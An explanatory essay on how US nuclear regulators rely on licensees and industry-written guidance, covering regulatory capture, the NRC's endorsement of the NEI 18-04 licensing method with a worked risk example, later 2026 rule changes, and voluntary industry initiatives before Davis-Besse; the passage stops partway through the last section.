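# Nuclear regulators' reliance on licensee expertise and industry-written guidance

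## Why nuclear regulators depend on the companies they license

A nuclear regulator is a government body that decides whether a company may build and run a nuclear plant, sets the conditions, and inspects the plant afterwards. In the United States that body is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Licensees, the companies that hold a regulator's licences, know their plants better than any outsider does. They hold the design data and operating records, and they or their suppliers employ most of the specialists in any given reactor type. Regulators have therefore come to accept safety methods written by the industry and to judge plants largely on data the industry supplies. The best-known failure of this arrangement was in Japan, where a parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima accident concluded that the utilities had captured their regulators.

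The dependence begins with the licence application. An applicant for a US operating licence submits a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, sets out its operating limits and analyses its safety. *The Nuclear Regulatory Process* (2007), by the US industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, calls this report the principal document on which the NRC bases its own safety evaluation. The licensee keeps the report up to date afterwards, and it remains a major source of information on the plant's current design. NRC reviewers can ask further questions, inspect the site and run a confirmatory analysis, which is their own calculation to check the licensee's. But this calculation usually starts from the licensee's description of the pipes, pumps and fuel, so it can help reviewers catch a modelling error, but a fault the licensee never recorded is much harder to catch.

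### Statute, regulation, guide and industry document

US nuclear rules come in four layers, each more detailed and less binding than the one above. The top layer is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which required licences for civilian reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In 1974 Congress gave the regulatory work to the new NRC and moved promotion elsewhere, eventually to the Department of Energy. The law obliges the NRC to ensure adequate protection, a minimum level of safety that must be met regardless of cost, but leaves the agency to work out what that means for a particular pump or fuel rod.

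The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes each regulation in draft, takes public comments and then publishes the final text in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which is why citations begin "10 CFR". Licensees must comply with these regulations, the NRC's orders and the terms of their licences.

Regulatory guides form the third layer. A regulatory guide is an NRC document that describes a way of meeting a regulation that NRC staff accept. Following it is voluntary, and a company may use another method if it can show that the method satisfies the regulation. In practice, companies have less freedom to depart from the NRC's preferred methods than this suggests. A licensee can commit itself in writing to a guide. The NRC also cited three guides in its regulation on codes and standards, which, as the Nuclear Energy Institute noted, in effect turned them into requirements.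 Applicants for operating licences must compare their plant with the Standard Review Plan, the manual that NRC reviewers work from, and justify every difference.

Engineering societies, research institutes and trade associations write the documents at the bottom. The NRC can endorse one of these documents, formally stating that it is an acceptable way to meet the agency's rules, with or without exceptions. The law doesn't require anyone to follow an endorsed document, but doing so is often the most predictable route to approval.

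The regulation on the contents of applications, 10 CFR 50.34, is binding but leaves much unspecified. Applicants must supply enough design information for the NRC to settle the safety questions before it issues a licence. The regulation does not list the accidents that the designer of a molten salt reactor, for example, should analyse, and most of the NRC's older guidance concerned reactors cooled by ordinary water. In the NRC's *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020), a regulatory guide for other designs, the staff endorsed a Nuclear Energy Institute document as "one acceptable method" for choosing those accidents, classifying equipment by its importance to safety and judging whether a design has enough layers of defence. They did so because coolants, fuels and safety systems differ too much among the new designs for one prescriptive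 checklist to fit them all.

### The organisations

Five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, head the NRC, and its staff carry out reviews and inspections. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) writes many of the guidance documents that the NRC endorses. The utilities' chief nuclear officers also use NEI to agree on voluntary industry initiatives, which are programmes that licensees undertake among themselves, sometimes in place of a new rule. The Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies largely fund, sends the NRC technical reports on matters such as component design and analytical models.

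Before 2012, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) oversaw Japan's nuclear plants. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power, so Japan still had a version of the double role that the US Congress had ended in 1974. A separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), wrote safety guidelines and reviewed NISA's work. The utilities dealt with their regulators through the Federation of Electric Power Companies (FEPC). The largest utility, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), operated the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

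### Capture by interest and capture by information

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. As early as 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the young Interstate Commerce Commission alone, predicting that with age it would take "the business and railroad view of things". The economist George Stigler turned the idea into a theory in 1971, arguing in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. One of his examples came from the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry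 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Stigler described industries that wanted the state to use its power against their rivals. The worry about nuclear safety is nearly the opposite, that licensees will obtain weaker or later rules. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this kind of capture "corrosive". The methods of influence are much the same in both cases. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, described how companies press members of Congress to put pressure on an agency and influence whom the White House appoints to run it, while officials who hope for a job in the industry are lenient with a future employer. These are all forms of capture by interest, because they work on what officials want or on who the officials are.

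Officials who want only to protect the public can still be captured by information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described one way this happens, using pollution rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency. The law requires the agency to consider everything that anyone submits. Companies submit a great deal of mostly technical material, public-interest groups run out of money and drop out, and the staff are left dealing with a single well-funded party. Wagner argued that this can happen even when the companies are not trying to manipulate anyone.

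At a nuclear plant, the problem is more often too little information than too much. Critics of a proprietary reactor design, for example, lack the data to contest it. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) presents a formal model of a similar shortage, in which knowledge of what each policy would do is concentrated in the firm, and the agency can learn only by watching the firm regulate itself. The more complex the policy, the more the outcome favours the firm. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and the NRC, which has its own research programme and inspectors, is better informed than the agency in the model. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, uses the term "informational capture" more loosely, for any regulator that hears mostly from people with the same perspective.

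Whether the second form counts as capture is disputed. Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. By that definition, a regulator is not captured if engineers mislead it unintentionally. But the distinction doesn't make people living near the plant any safer, so it makes sense to look for both forms.

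To establish capture by interest, Carpenter and Moss require an explicit and contestable account of what the public interest was, proof that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and proof that the industry intended this shift and plausibly caused much of it. They think people diagnose capture far too readily. They point out that Olney's letter shows only what one interested observer expected of the commission, not how it behaved. Shapiro requires less evidence and would presume capture when an agency consistently adopts the policies its industry favours, though the agency could rebut the presumption. That standard is probably too low for nuclear guidance. When the industry drafts a method and discusses it with the staff for years, the staff can be expected to accept it, so a long run of acceptances means little unless one knows what the staff changed.

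Evidence of capture by interest tends to lie outside the technical record, in lobbying, in careers, or in a staff recommendation that managers dropped after the industry objected. Dependence on information shows in the technical record itself. The regulator had no data of its own, could not reproduce the licensee's result, or heard from no competent critic, and its conclusion did not hold up when someone independent checked it. Ordinary cooperation also involves frequent meetings, shared drafts and agreement at the end, but the staff are able to test what the industry tells them, record their reasons for accepting it, and sometimes reject it.

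### The case for reliance and the case against

The best argument for relying on licensees is that they are usually right about their own plants. An outsider who writes a detailed rule for equipment they have never run may well make the plant worse. Reiss (2014) argued that close ties between agency and industry improve the agency's information, raise compliance and prevent unintended consequences, and that an adversarial relationship has drawbacks of its own. The 2017 model supports part of this argument. When the agency's aims diverge from the firm's, the firm invests less in regulating itself because it fears that the agency will take the results and use them for its own ends, so a hostile regulator may have less to learn from the firm.

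Reliance also saves money and time. If the NRC reviews one industry method thoroughly, dozens of applicants can use it, and the government need not pay for a second set of specialists in every reactor type. The NRC's staff expected the method they endorsed in 2020 to steer applicants away from excessive detail on the less important parts of a plant, and so to make reviews more efficient. Congress has favoured the general approach since 1995, when it directed federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies. (A trade association writing for its own members is a different kind of author from a consensus committee, so the 1995 law lends only partial support to endorsing NEI documents.)

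Another reason is that US law and practice make the licensee primarily responsible for operating a plant safely. If a regulator prescribed every method, it would become partly responsible for the design, and the licensee could blame a bad outcome on the instructions it had followed. Letting the licensee choose its methods keeps responsibility with the people who run the plant from hour to hour.

A licensee that knows its plant well will not necessarily report on it candidly, and much of what passes for technical knowledge contains a judgement about values, such as how rare an earthquake must be before a designer may ignore it. *Beyond regulatory capture*, a paper on protecting the electric grid from cyberattack, makes this point about expertise in general. It also names nuclear power among the industries whose risks are spread widely and lie far in the future. According to the paper, companies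 in these industries tend to ignore the risks they produce, but are often the only ones with the knowledge needed to regulate them. The licensee knows the most about such a risk and also has a financial reason to judge it small.

Relying on licensees saves resources but also has drawbacks. Staff who never do a calculation themselves lose the ability to tell a good one from a bad one, so they rely on the licensee more in the next review. Wagner observed that officials short of time, even those who believe in their agency's mission, may be relieved when industry writes the rule for them. If every plant uses the same method, one mistake in it can affect them all. The licensee is legally responsible, but after a serious accident much of the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision.

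Both sides of this debate agree that licensees know more than regulators. They disagree about how much a regulator must be able to do for itself before it can safely accept what licensees tell it. The arguments for reliance are strong only where someone outside the industry could find a serious error and act on it.

### Four questions to ask of any case

An NEI document, an engineering society's standard and a rule written by NRC staff may contain identical equations, but the people who wrote them faced different pressures when deciding what to leave out.

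An independent method is of limited use if all its data comes from the licensee. NRC staff can do better by running an industry method on their own measurements.

The NRC gets independent advice on reactor safety from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that the Atomic Energy Act established to advise the commissioners. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the NRC announced in November 2026 that it would concentrate the committee's reviews on novel and safety-significant issues, partly to meet licensing deadlines set by a presidential order. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, presented the change as a way to put the committee's expertise where it matters most. It also makes the judgement that an issue is routine more important. Under another 2026 rule, applicants for commercial licences can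 draw on safety authorisations that the Department of Energy or the Department of War gave to demonstration reactors. The first check on such a design then comes from outside the NRC, and in the Department of Energy's case from the agency that inherited the role of promoting nuclear power.

Licensees can decline a voluntary guide. The NRC can decline to endorse a method, or endorse it with exceptions, and members of the public can ask for a hearing on a change to a licence. Refusal is hardest for the NRC once a plant is running, because the backfit rule (10 CFR 50.109) limits when it may impose new requirements on existing plants. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed in September 2026 to change how it sets such requirements, so that limit may change. Even with the legal power to refuse, a regulator can be unable to use it if its staff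 cannot explain what is wrong with the licensee's answer.

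## An industry method for licensing new reactors: NEI 18-04 and its endorsement

NRC staff endorsed the industry document NEI 18-04 in 2020 for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. Over decades, engineers have compiled lists of the accidents to analyse for water-cooled plants. The new designs have no such list, so a designer who follows NEI 18-04 derives one from a probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how often each kind of accident would happen and how much harm it would do.

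### Drafting the method, 2017–2020

Southern Company, a utility group that runs nuclear plants in the south-eastern United States, led the Licensing Modernization Project, which produced the document. NEI coordinated the project and the Department of Energy shared the cost, according to the NRC's page on the work. The project's engineers adapted methods from an earlier government programme for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. In 2017 they drafted papers for the NRC on choosing accidents, risk assessment, equipment classification and defence in depth. In May 2018 they gave NRC staff a combined draft. The next version, Southern Company's *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Guidance for Non-Light Water Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2018), followed in August with changes since May marked.

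NRC staff were involved with the method well before NEI formally asked the agency to endorse it. In that application, *Request for NRC Endorsement of NEI 18-04, Rev. 1*, Tschiltz (2019) wrote that the industry had held numerous meetings with the staff and several with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Reactor designers had also tried the method on their own plans in table-top exercises. Oklo, a reactor start-up, piloted the NRC's own draft guide in September 2018, eight months before the NRC opened that draft to public comment. One document from the Licensing Modernization Project lists the NRC as a technical contributor, alongside NEI and the Idaho National Laboratory. October 2018 slides by Reckley (2018), the NRC's technical lead on the guide, already contained a staff recommendation that the commissioners approve the approach.

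The public comment period ran from 3 May to 2 July 2019 and drew one comment. In August NEI submitted Revision 1, which, according to Tschiltz, differed from the August 2018 draft only in editorial clarifications and corrections. The staff put the method to the commissioners in December.

The commissioners approved it on 26 May 2020. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2020) records that they considered it reasonable and wanted the staff to keep examining their own thinking critically. The commissioners also told the staff to adapt parts of the existing rules to "the significantly lower risks inherent in the design of advanced reactors". It is odd to assume the risks are lower, since a designer is supposed to use the method to find out how large they are. The NRC published the endorsement in June as Regulatory Guide 1.233.

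Little about this history was unusual except its scale. In 2009 NEI asked the NRC to endorse a document on finding and fixing problems during construction, and a letter from the NRC shows the same pattern of public meetings, written staff comments and discussion of each comment with NEI. NEI has also tried to write the procedure down. Under its *Draft Regulatory Issue Resolution Protocol* (2014), which concerned fuel factories rather than reactors, the NRC and the industry would first agree on a statement of the problem. The NRC would then draft the regulatory basis for a solution, the industry would comment on it, and the two would carry out a joint plan. One permitted outcome was new NEI guidance endorsed by the NRC. The draft left the NRC free to act on its own if new safety information emerged. It made a general promise of transparency but included no stage for third parties to take part.

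### How a designer chooses the accidents

The designer starts with a provisional list of accidents, drawn from experience with other reactors and from techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each component could fail and what would follow. The designer then builds the risk assessment, which describes accidents as event sequences. A sequence consists of an initiating event, such as a leaking pipe, and everything that works or fails afterwards until the plant reaches a stable end state. The designer groups similar sequences into families, adds up the yearly frequencies within each family and assigns the family to a category.

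The categories and dose targets below come from the April 2019 version of NEI's *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development*. The dose, measured in rem, is what a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area would receive in the 30 days after a release began. An average person receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural background radiation.

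| Category | Average frequency at one plant | Dose target |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | Once in 100 years or more often | 0.1 rem for a yearly event, rising to 1 rem at once in 10 years and level after that |
| Design-basis event | Once in 100 to once in 10,000 years | Rises from 1 rem to 25 rem |
| Beyond-design-basis event | Once in 10,000 to once in 2 million years | Rises from 25 rem to 750 rem |

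Most of these figures come from government rules. The NRC's yearly limit for members of the public is 0.1 rem, the Environmental Protection Agency uses 1 rem as a guide for protective action such as evacuation, and 25 rem is the reference dose for accidents in 10 CFR 50.34. The last point is 750 rem, a dose that is usually fatal if received quickly, at a frequency of once in 2 million years. NEI chose it so that no single event would breach the NRC's safety goal for early deaths.

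Between these points the target is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. For a design-basis event with yearly frequency f, the target dose is about (0.01/f)^0.7 rem. The target dose therefore rises more slowly than the frequency falls. An event that happens once in 10,000 years is 100 times rarer than one that happens once a century, but its target dose is only 25 times higher. NEI chose this slope on the principle that people are more averse to large accidents than to small ones with the same average harm.

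Three further limits apply to the whole plant, so that a design with too many small risks cannot pass. The total frequency of events that give a dose above 0.1 rem at the site boundary must not exceed one a year. The average risk of early death for people living within a mile must stay below 5 in 10 million a year, and the average risk of a fatal cancer within ten miles below 2 in a million a year.

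### A worked example

Suppose a coolant pipe in a hypothetical reactor leaks about once in 50 years, and the valve meant to isolate the leak fails to close one time in 20. The two failures then occur together 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. This is a design-basis event with a target dose of 5 rem. The designer's model gives a dose of 2 rem, which is within the target. The event still counts as risk-significant, because the threshold for that is 1 per cent of the target.

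The designer next works out which safety functions keep the dose down. The plant has a filter on the building's ventilation and a passive cooling system, which relies on air circulating naturally around the reactor vessel. Without the cooling, the dose would be 40 rem, which exceeds the target, so cooling is a required safety function. The designer must choose equipment to perform it and classify that equipment as safety-related, the strictest of three classes. Without the filter, the dose would rise only to 4 rem, which is within the target.

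The designer then analyzes the event again in a more traditional way, assuming that only the safety-related equipment works and making conservative assumptions about everything else. If the calculated dose is 12 rem, the plant passes, because the limit for this calculation is the 25 rem in the regulation, not the 5 rem on the graph.

The filter may belong in NEI 18-04's middle class, which covers equipment that is not safety-related but still needs special treatment, such as reliability targets and extra testing. It belongs there if the plant needs it for defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to a release. The main guideline is that each event should meet at least two independent safeguards. A panel of experts appointed by the designer applies this guideline, asks whether the risk assessment has missed anything and considers matters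 that are hard to quantify, such as training and maintenance. The NRC staff's guide makes the designer responsible both for building in defence in depth and for evaluating whether there is enough of it.

### Where the frequencies come from

Every frequency in this procedure comes from the applicant's risk assessment, and the doses come from the applicant's model of how radioactive material would escape through the fuel, the coolant and the building. Fleming, Wallace and Afzali (2018), writing as members of the project, stated in *Use of PRA to Select Licensing Basis Events* that the design teams select the events and justify the selection, and that the regulator reviews the result.

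Changing one input can have large effects. If the designer of the invented reactor estimated that the valve failed one time in 400 instead of one in 20, the combined event would happen once in 20,000 years. It would become a beyond-design-basis event, and its target would rise from 5 rem to about 39. The designer would no longer have to run the conservative analysis for it, and at 2 rem it would not require them to classify any equipment as safety-related. The estimate might be for a valve that nobody had yet operated in molten salt.

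NEI included a safeguard against this. The designer must estimate the uncertainty in each event's frequency and, if the range crosses a boundary between categories, assess the event in both. With a realistic range, the valve event would probably remain a design-basis event. However, the safeguard depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate, which the applicant also makes.

Early in a design these estimates are rough. Fleming and colleagues wrote that the first risk assessment would use generic data and engineering judgement, good enough for "order of magnitude estimates", which could be wrong by a factor of about ten. They expected designers to refine the figures repeatedly before applying for a licence. They acknowledged that new reactors lack operating experience, but pointed out that Norman Rasmussen's team also had no data from operating plants when it produced the first risk assessment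 of water-cooled reactors in the 1970s. But in 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of Rasmussen's study, after reviewers concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties.

The project's demonstrations also favoured designs with good data. The Licensing Modernization Project's report on selecting events, *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors*, used examples from a gas-cooled reactor and a sodium-cooled reactor. According to the project's companion volume on risk assessment, the B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences reviewed the drafts and observed that these two families of reactor had a long history of risk assessment, while other new designs were at a much earlier stage. Later trials covered harder cases, including a molten salt reactor and a microreactor. But designers can follow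 the steps in a trial and still get the frequencies wrong.

The method depends on these assessments, which would be easier for NRC reviewers to judge if they had an agreed standard for what a good one contains. Engineering societies had issued such a standard for trial use in 2013, but when the NRC gave NEI 18-04 its final endorsement in 2020, it had not endorsed any standard for reactors of this kind. The staff said they would develop review strategies for individual applications in the meantime. In March 2022 the NRC issued a trial guide on the subject. After the trial period ended in May 2024, the staff reissued the guide, still as a trial, because some technical issues remained and they wanted to test it on real applications.

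### The only public comment

Richard Denning of Columbus, Ohio, submitted the only comment on the draft guide. He and his co-author, Vinod Mubayi, argued that the dose target had no strong technical basis and that an analyst could change the result by grouping accidents differently.

Suppose that a family of leaks has a combined frequency of once in 5,000 years and gives a dose of 20 rem. The NEI 18-04 target at that frequency is about 15 rem, so the family exceeds it. If the analyst instead treats leaks in four different pipes as four separate events, each happening once in 20,000 years, the target for each is 39 rem. All four events, at 20 rem each, are then well below the target, although the plant is the same.

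Denning and Mubayi proposed applying the curve to totals as well. For each dose, an analyst would add up the frequencies of all accidents that exceed it and compare the sum with the curve, so splitting a family of accidents would not change the result.

In the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide (DG)-1353* (2020), the staff agreed that this might be a viable alternative with some advantages, but declined to change the guide. They said the method already included limits on cumulative risk, and that they expected consensus standards, the designer's decision-making process, peer review and their own reviews to deal with analysts who redefined events to get a more favorable result.

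This reply is only partly convincing. Splitting a family does not affect the plant-wide limits, which counts in the method's favour, but those limits are much looser than the curve in a case like this. The first allows doses above 0.1 rem up to once a year, and the leaks happen once in 5,000 years. The other two average the risk over everyone within one mile or ten miles. As for the other protections, the NRC had not yet endorsed the consensus standard, and the designer runs the decision-making process. That left peer review and the staff's own scrutiny. A reviewer who looked for split families could certainly find them, so a competent regulator can manage this weakness.

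NEI also wrote to the staff about the comment, but it is hard to say whether that made any difference, since the staff gave technical reasons of their own. It is more telling that a method meant for every new type of reactor drew only one comment from outside the industry in 60 days. The industry had made its case earlier, in years of meetings, and little was left to settle when the public could comment. Unlike in Wagner's account of pollution rules, nobody had overwhelmed the docket with filings.

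### What the staff changed

In Regulatory Guide 1.233 the NRC staff took "no significant exceptions" to NEI 18-04. They did add clarifications, most of which preserve their freedom to disagree with an applicant later:

- The dose target is a tool for ranking events, and an applicant who meets it has not thereby met a legal limit.
- Once in 2 million years is not a hard cut-off. Designers should still look at rarer events for "cliff-edge effects", where a small change in conditions makes an accident suddenly much worse.
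- If an applicant sets the earthquake or flood that a plant must withstand by a method the NRC has not approved, the staff will review that method separately.
- Equipment that supports a safety system belongs in the same class as the system, even if it does not appear in the risk assessment.
- The staff make no finding on NEI's proposals for handling changes to a plant after it has a licence.

Two other clarifications concern places where NEI 18-04 departs from the NRC's rules. One concerns the term "safety-related", which NEI uses differently from the definition in 10 CFR 50.2, so equipment that would be safety-related in a water-cooled plant may not be in a new one. The staff accepted NEI's usage but told applicants to identify any exemptions from the regulations that they would need as a result.

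The other is the single-failure criterion. Designers of water-cooled plants must show that the safety systems would still work if any one component failed, however reliable that component is. NEI argued that new reactors do not need this test, because their designers assess combinations of failures by probability and check for several layers of defence. The staff agreed. The commissioners had already approved the principle in 2003, so the change did not rest on the industry's argument alone. But it does make the risk assessment more important, because the new test depends on knowing how often things fail, which the single-failure test does not require.

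The short list of objections is a poor measure of how hard the staff pressed for changes, because they had commented on drafts for more than two years and any serious disagreement was likely to be raised and settled then. The changes that NEI and Southern Company made at the staff's request would be a better measure, but the final endorsement does not record them.

### Voluntary guidance with a predictable result

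NEI 18-04 is voluntary, like any method in a regulatory guide, and the NRC staff said they did not intend to use the guide to impose new requirements on existing licensees. The endorsement does not cover other industry documents that NEI 18-04 cites, unless the NRC has adopted or endorsed them separately.

An applicant who uses NEI 18-04 knows in advance that the staff accept the method, so the review can focus on whether the applicant has applied it properly and whether the numbers are sound. NEI gave this reason when it asked for endorsement, which Tschiltz called essential to "a streamlined and predictable licensing pathway". Endorsement does not guarantee a licence, and a reviewer can still reject the risk assessment or ask for more safety equipment.

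The staff wrote that a developer who chose another method would have to keep the single-failure criterion or justify dropping it. They also warned that the equipment classes might not be valid outside the full NEI procedure. A developer therefore can't easily use only the parts that suit its design, and must adopt the whole method to use its most permissive part.

Later guidance builds on NEI 18-04. In *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive Content-of-Application Methodology to Inform the Licensing Basis*, NRC staff endorsed NEI 21-07, which explains how applicants who have used NEI 18-04 should write a safety analysis report. Developers have also adopted the method. According to a 2026 NRC document, X-energy bases its licensing approach for the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor it is designing, on NEI 18-04.

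NEI documents also underlie guides on ordinary subjects. NRC's *Standard Format and Content for Applications to Renew Nuclear Power Plant Operating Licenses* (2020) endorses one for plants seeking a second licence extension. NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 72.48, 'Changes, Tests, and Experiments'* (2020) proposes to endorse another, on changes to spent-fuel storage. Other such documents include NEI 96-07, on changes that owners may make to their plants without NRC approval, and NEI 12-06, on emergency equipment after Fukushima.

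The 1995 law on outside standards, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, does not really cover NEI's guidance documents. Under the government's guidance on the law, a consensus body should be open to interested parties, balance their interests and offer a way to appeal. The committee of engineering societies that wrote the risk assessment standard is the kind of body Congress had in mind. NEI describes its role as "establishing unified policy on behalf of its members", which rules out a balance of interests. The NRC doesn't need the 1995 law to endorse an NEI document, since it can tell applicants what it will accept.

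### Exceptions and a refusal

The staff have been less accommodating about other NEI documents. NEI 15-03 concerns technical specifications, the operating limits that form part of a plant's licence. Occasionally a licensee discovers that one of these limits is too lax to keep the plant safe, and must then get the NRC's approval to correct it. Most licensees have handled this properly, but some failed to report the problem, waited a long time before asking for a correction or decided that an internal instruction to operators was enough. NEI wrote its guidance after a suggestion at an NRC conference in 2014.

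NRC's *Dispositioning of Technical Specifications That Are Insufficient to Ensure Plant Safety* (2019), a draft guide, proposed to endorse NEI's document with exceptions. NEI had written that no binding requirement defined "timely" correction, so the schedule should depend on the problem's importance to safety. The NRC staff disagreed, citing a regulation that requires prompt correction, and said that licensees should normally finish by the end of the next refuelling outage, with more time for complex cases. They also objected to NEI's definition of a faulty limit and rejected the concept of a "condition adverse to regulatory compliance", which NEI had brought in from another of its documents. The staff held that a limit too weak to ensure safety was a defect in the plant's condition, and that the ordinary duty to fix defects applied.

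The NRC withheld endorsement altogether from NEI 13-10 revision 5, on cybersecurity. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *Industry cyber guide needs more work, say nuclear regulators*, the agency told NEI that the document defined safety functions too narrowly, and that the definition should include systems that a plant relies on during and after a security incident. A licensee that left such a system off its list of systems to protect could have protected the wrong computers. The agency asked for more work on the document but did not reject industry guidance on the subject.

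In both cases the staff could say exactly what was wrong. They had decades of experience with faulty operating limits, including with licensees who were slow to correct them, and a regulation whose wording contradicted NEI's. They had no comparable record for molten salt reactors against which to check the industry's text. The staff may have accepted NEI 18-04 readily because it was a better document, and it went through far more joint drafting than most. They may also have accepted it because nobody at the agency could yet know where it would fail.

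### The 2026 rules and the next NEI papers

NEI wrote its method to work within the NRC's existing regulations, which are now changing. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the agency to rewrite its rules. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) announced a proposed rule covering nearly every stage of a plant's life, from design approval to decommissioning, and described it as the most comprehensive update to reactor licensing in decades. The proposal was also meant to serve the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on modernising nuclear licensing. Ho Nieh, the chairman, said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

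Under the proposal, applicants and licensees could use risk-informed methods instead of traditional safety analyses. They could also use a different quality assurance standard, and any type of reactor could have an emergency planning zone sized to its own risks. The NRC would focus its construction oversight on the systems that matter most for safety. It allowed 45 days for comments on the whole package, compared with the 60 days it had allowed for the draft guide on NEI 18-04 alone.

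Guidance will matter more if the NRC adopts rules of this kind. A rule that lets applicants show safety by a risk calculation needs more explanation than one that prescribes a specific test, because engineers can't use it until someone decides which accidents to include, how to treat uncertainty and where to stop the analysis. For new reactors, NEI has usually been the first to answer these questions.

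The October 2026 rule that lets commercial applicants draw on the government's authorisations of demonstration reactors could improve the data, because a reactor that has run can provide failure rates where designers now use judgement. A few years' operation of one small reactor would still provide almost no direct evidence about events expected once in 10,000 years. It would help most with common failures, such as the leaking pipe and the sticking valve in the example above. Analysts use the rates of these failures to calculate the rates of rare events.

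In January 2026, NEI also asked the NRC to endorse a method for choosing the earthquake that determines the size of a plant's emergency planning zone, the area where authorities prepare protective measures in advance (Facemire, 2026, *Request for NRC Review and Endorsement of NEI White Paper*). NEI had submitted a first version in May 2024 and revised it after NRC staff commented on it at a public meeting that December.

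NEI (2026) proposed that applicants consider shaking twice as strong as the ground motion calculated for the site, or an earthquake with a peak ground acceleration equal to gravity, whichever is lower. At sites where a peak ground acceleration equal to gravity is likely more often than about once in 33,000 years, applicants could use the once-in-33,000-years earthquake instead. Geologists can help estimate how strong that earthquake would be at a given site, but their expertise doesn't settle whether people living nearby should have an evacuation plan for a rarer one. The NRC would decide that, among other things, by endorsing the paper.

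## Voluntary industry programmes and the Davis-Besse reactor, 1993–2002

A voluntary industry initiative can take the place of a regulation, whereas an industry document endorsed by the NRC leaves the underlying regulation in force. NRC staff spent the late 1990s working out when such a replacement was acceptable, but dropped their draft guidelines in August 2001. Seven months later, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. The industry had told the NRC in 1993 that inspections would catch such damage well before it became dangerous, and the NRC had agreed without checking that the inspections worked.

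### Commitments in place of requirements

By 1999, NRC staff had for several years urged licensees to tackle some problems jointly instead of waiting for a rule. Japan's regulators similarly left measures against severe accidents to the utilities. The NRC's commissioners asked how far this approach could go. *The Use by Industry of Voluntary Initiatives in the Regulatory Process* (Travers, 1999), a staff paper also known as SECY-99-063, divided initiatives into four categories. The first three match the grounds on which the backfit rule lets the NRC impose new requirements.

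| Purpose of the initiative | Example | Could it replace NRC action? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. To ensure adequate protection, or redefine it | None | No |
| 2. To make sure that plants meet existing requirements | Boiling Water Reactor Vessel Internals Project | Yes |
| 3. To raise safety substantially, at a justified cost | NEI's guidelines on monitoring maintenance | Yes |
| 4. To deal with a matter that concerns the industry but perhaps not the NRC | A common approach to deciding who may enter a site | There may be none to replace |

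The staff had discussed the idea at a public meeting in Chicago in September 1998. Most participants, including some from industry and environmental groups, thought adequate protection was the NRC's job. Travers agreed, because initiatives "would be based on commitments rather than requirements". A licensee that breaks a requirement breaks the law, whereas a commitment is a written promise to the NRC. If a licensee drops a commitment, the agency may have to show that the lapse affects safety before it can take much action. Travers acknowledged that this could cost the NRC more than ordinary enforcement.

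His model for the second category was the Boiling Water Reactor Vessel Internals Project, in which utilities wrote common guidelines for dealing with cracks in the metal parts inside their reactor vessels. The guidelines covered how much to inspect and how often, how to judge a flaw and how to repair it, starting with the parts that mattered most for safety. Every US owner of a boiling water reactor joined, and each promised either to follow the guidelines or to tell the NRC where its plant departed from them. The project's representatives also accepted that the work came under each plant's quality assurance programme, which NRC regulations require, so the promise had some legal backing.

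Travers expected the initiatives to save both the NRC and its licensees money, mainly by reducing the number of generic letters, in which the NRC asks a whole class of licensees about a problem. He had too little experience with the initiatives to estimate the savings. He wanted formal guidelines within a year on public access to information, the tracking of commitments, inspection and enforcement.

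### Objections from both sides

The NRC published draft guidelines for comment in August 2000. The commissioners asked the staff to include the example of a rule on accident risks during shutdowns. Vietti-Cook recorded that the staff had found the rule would pass the backfit test as a safety enhancement. The commissioners dropped it because they judged existing industry practice adequate. They also noted that it would not be appropriate at the time to enforce the NEI guidelines on which that practice relied.

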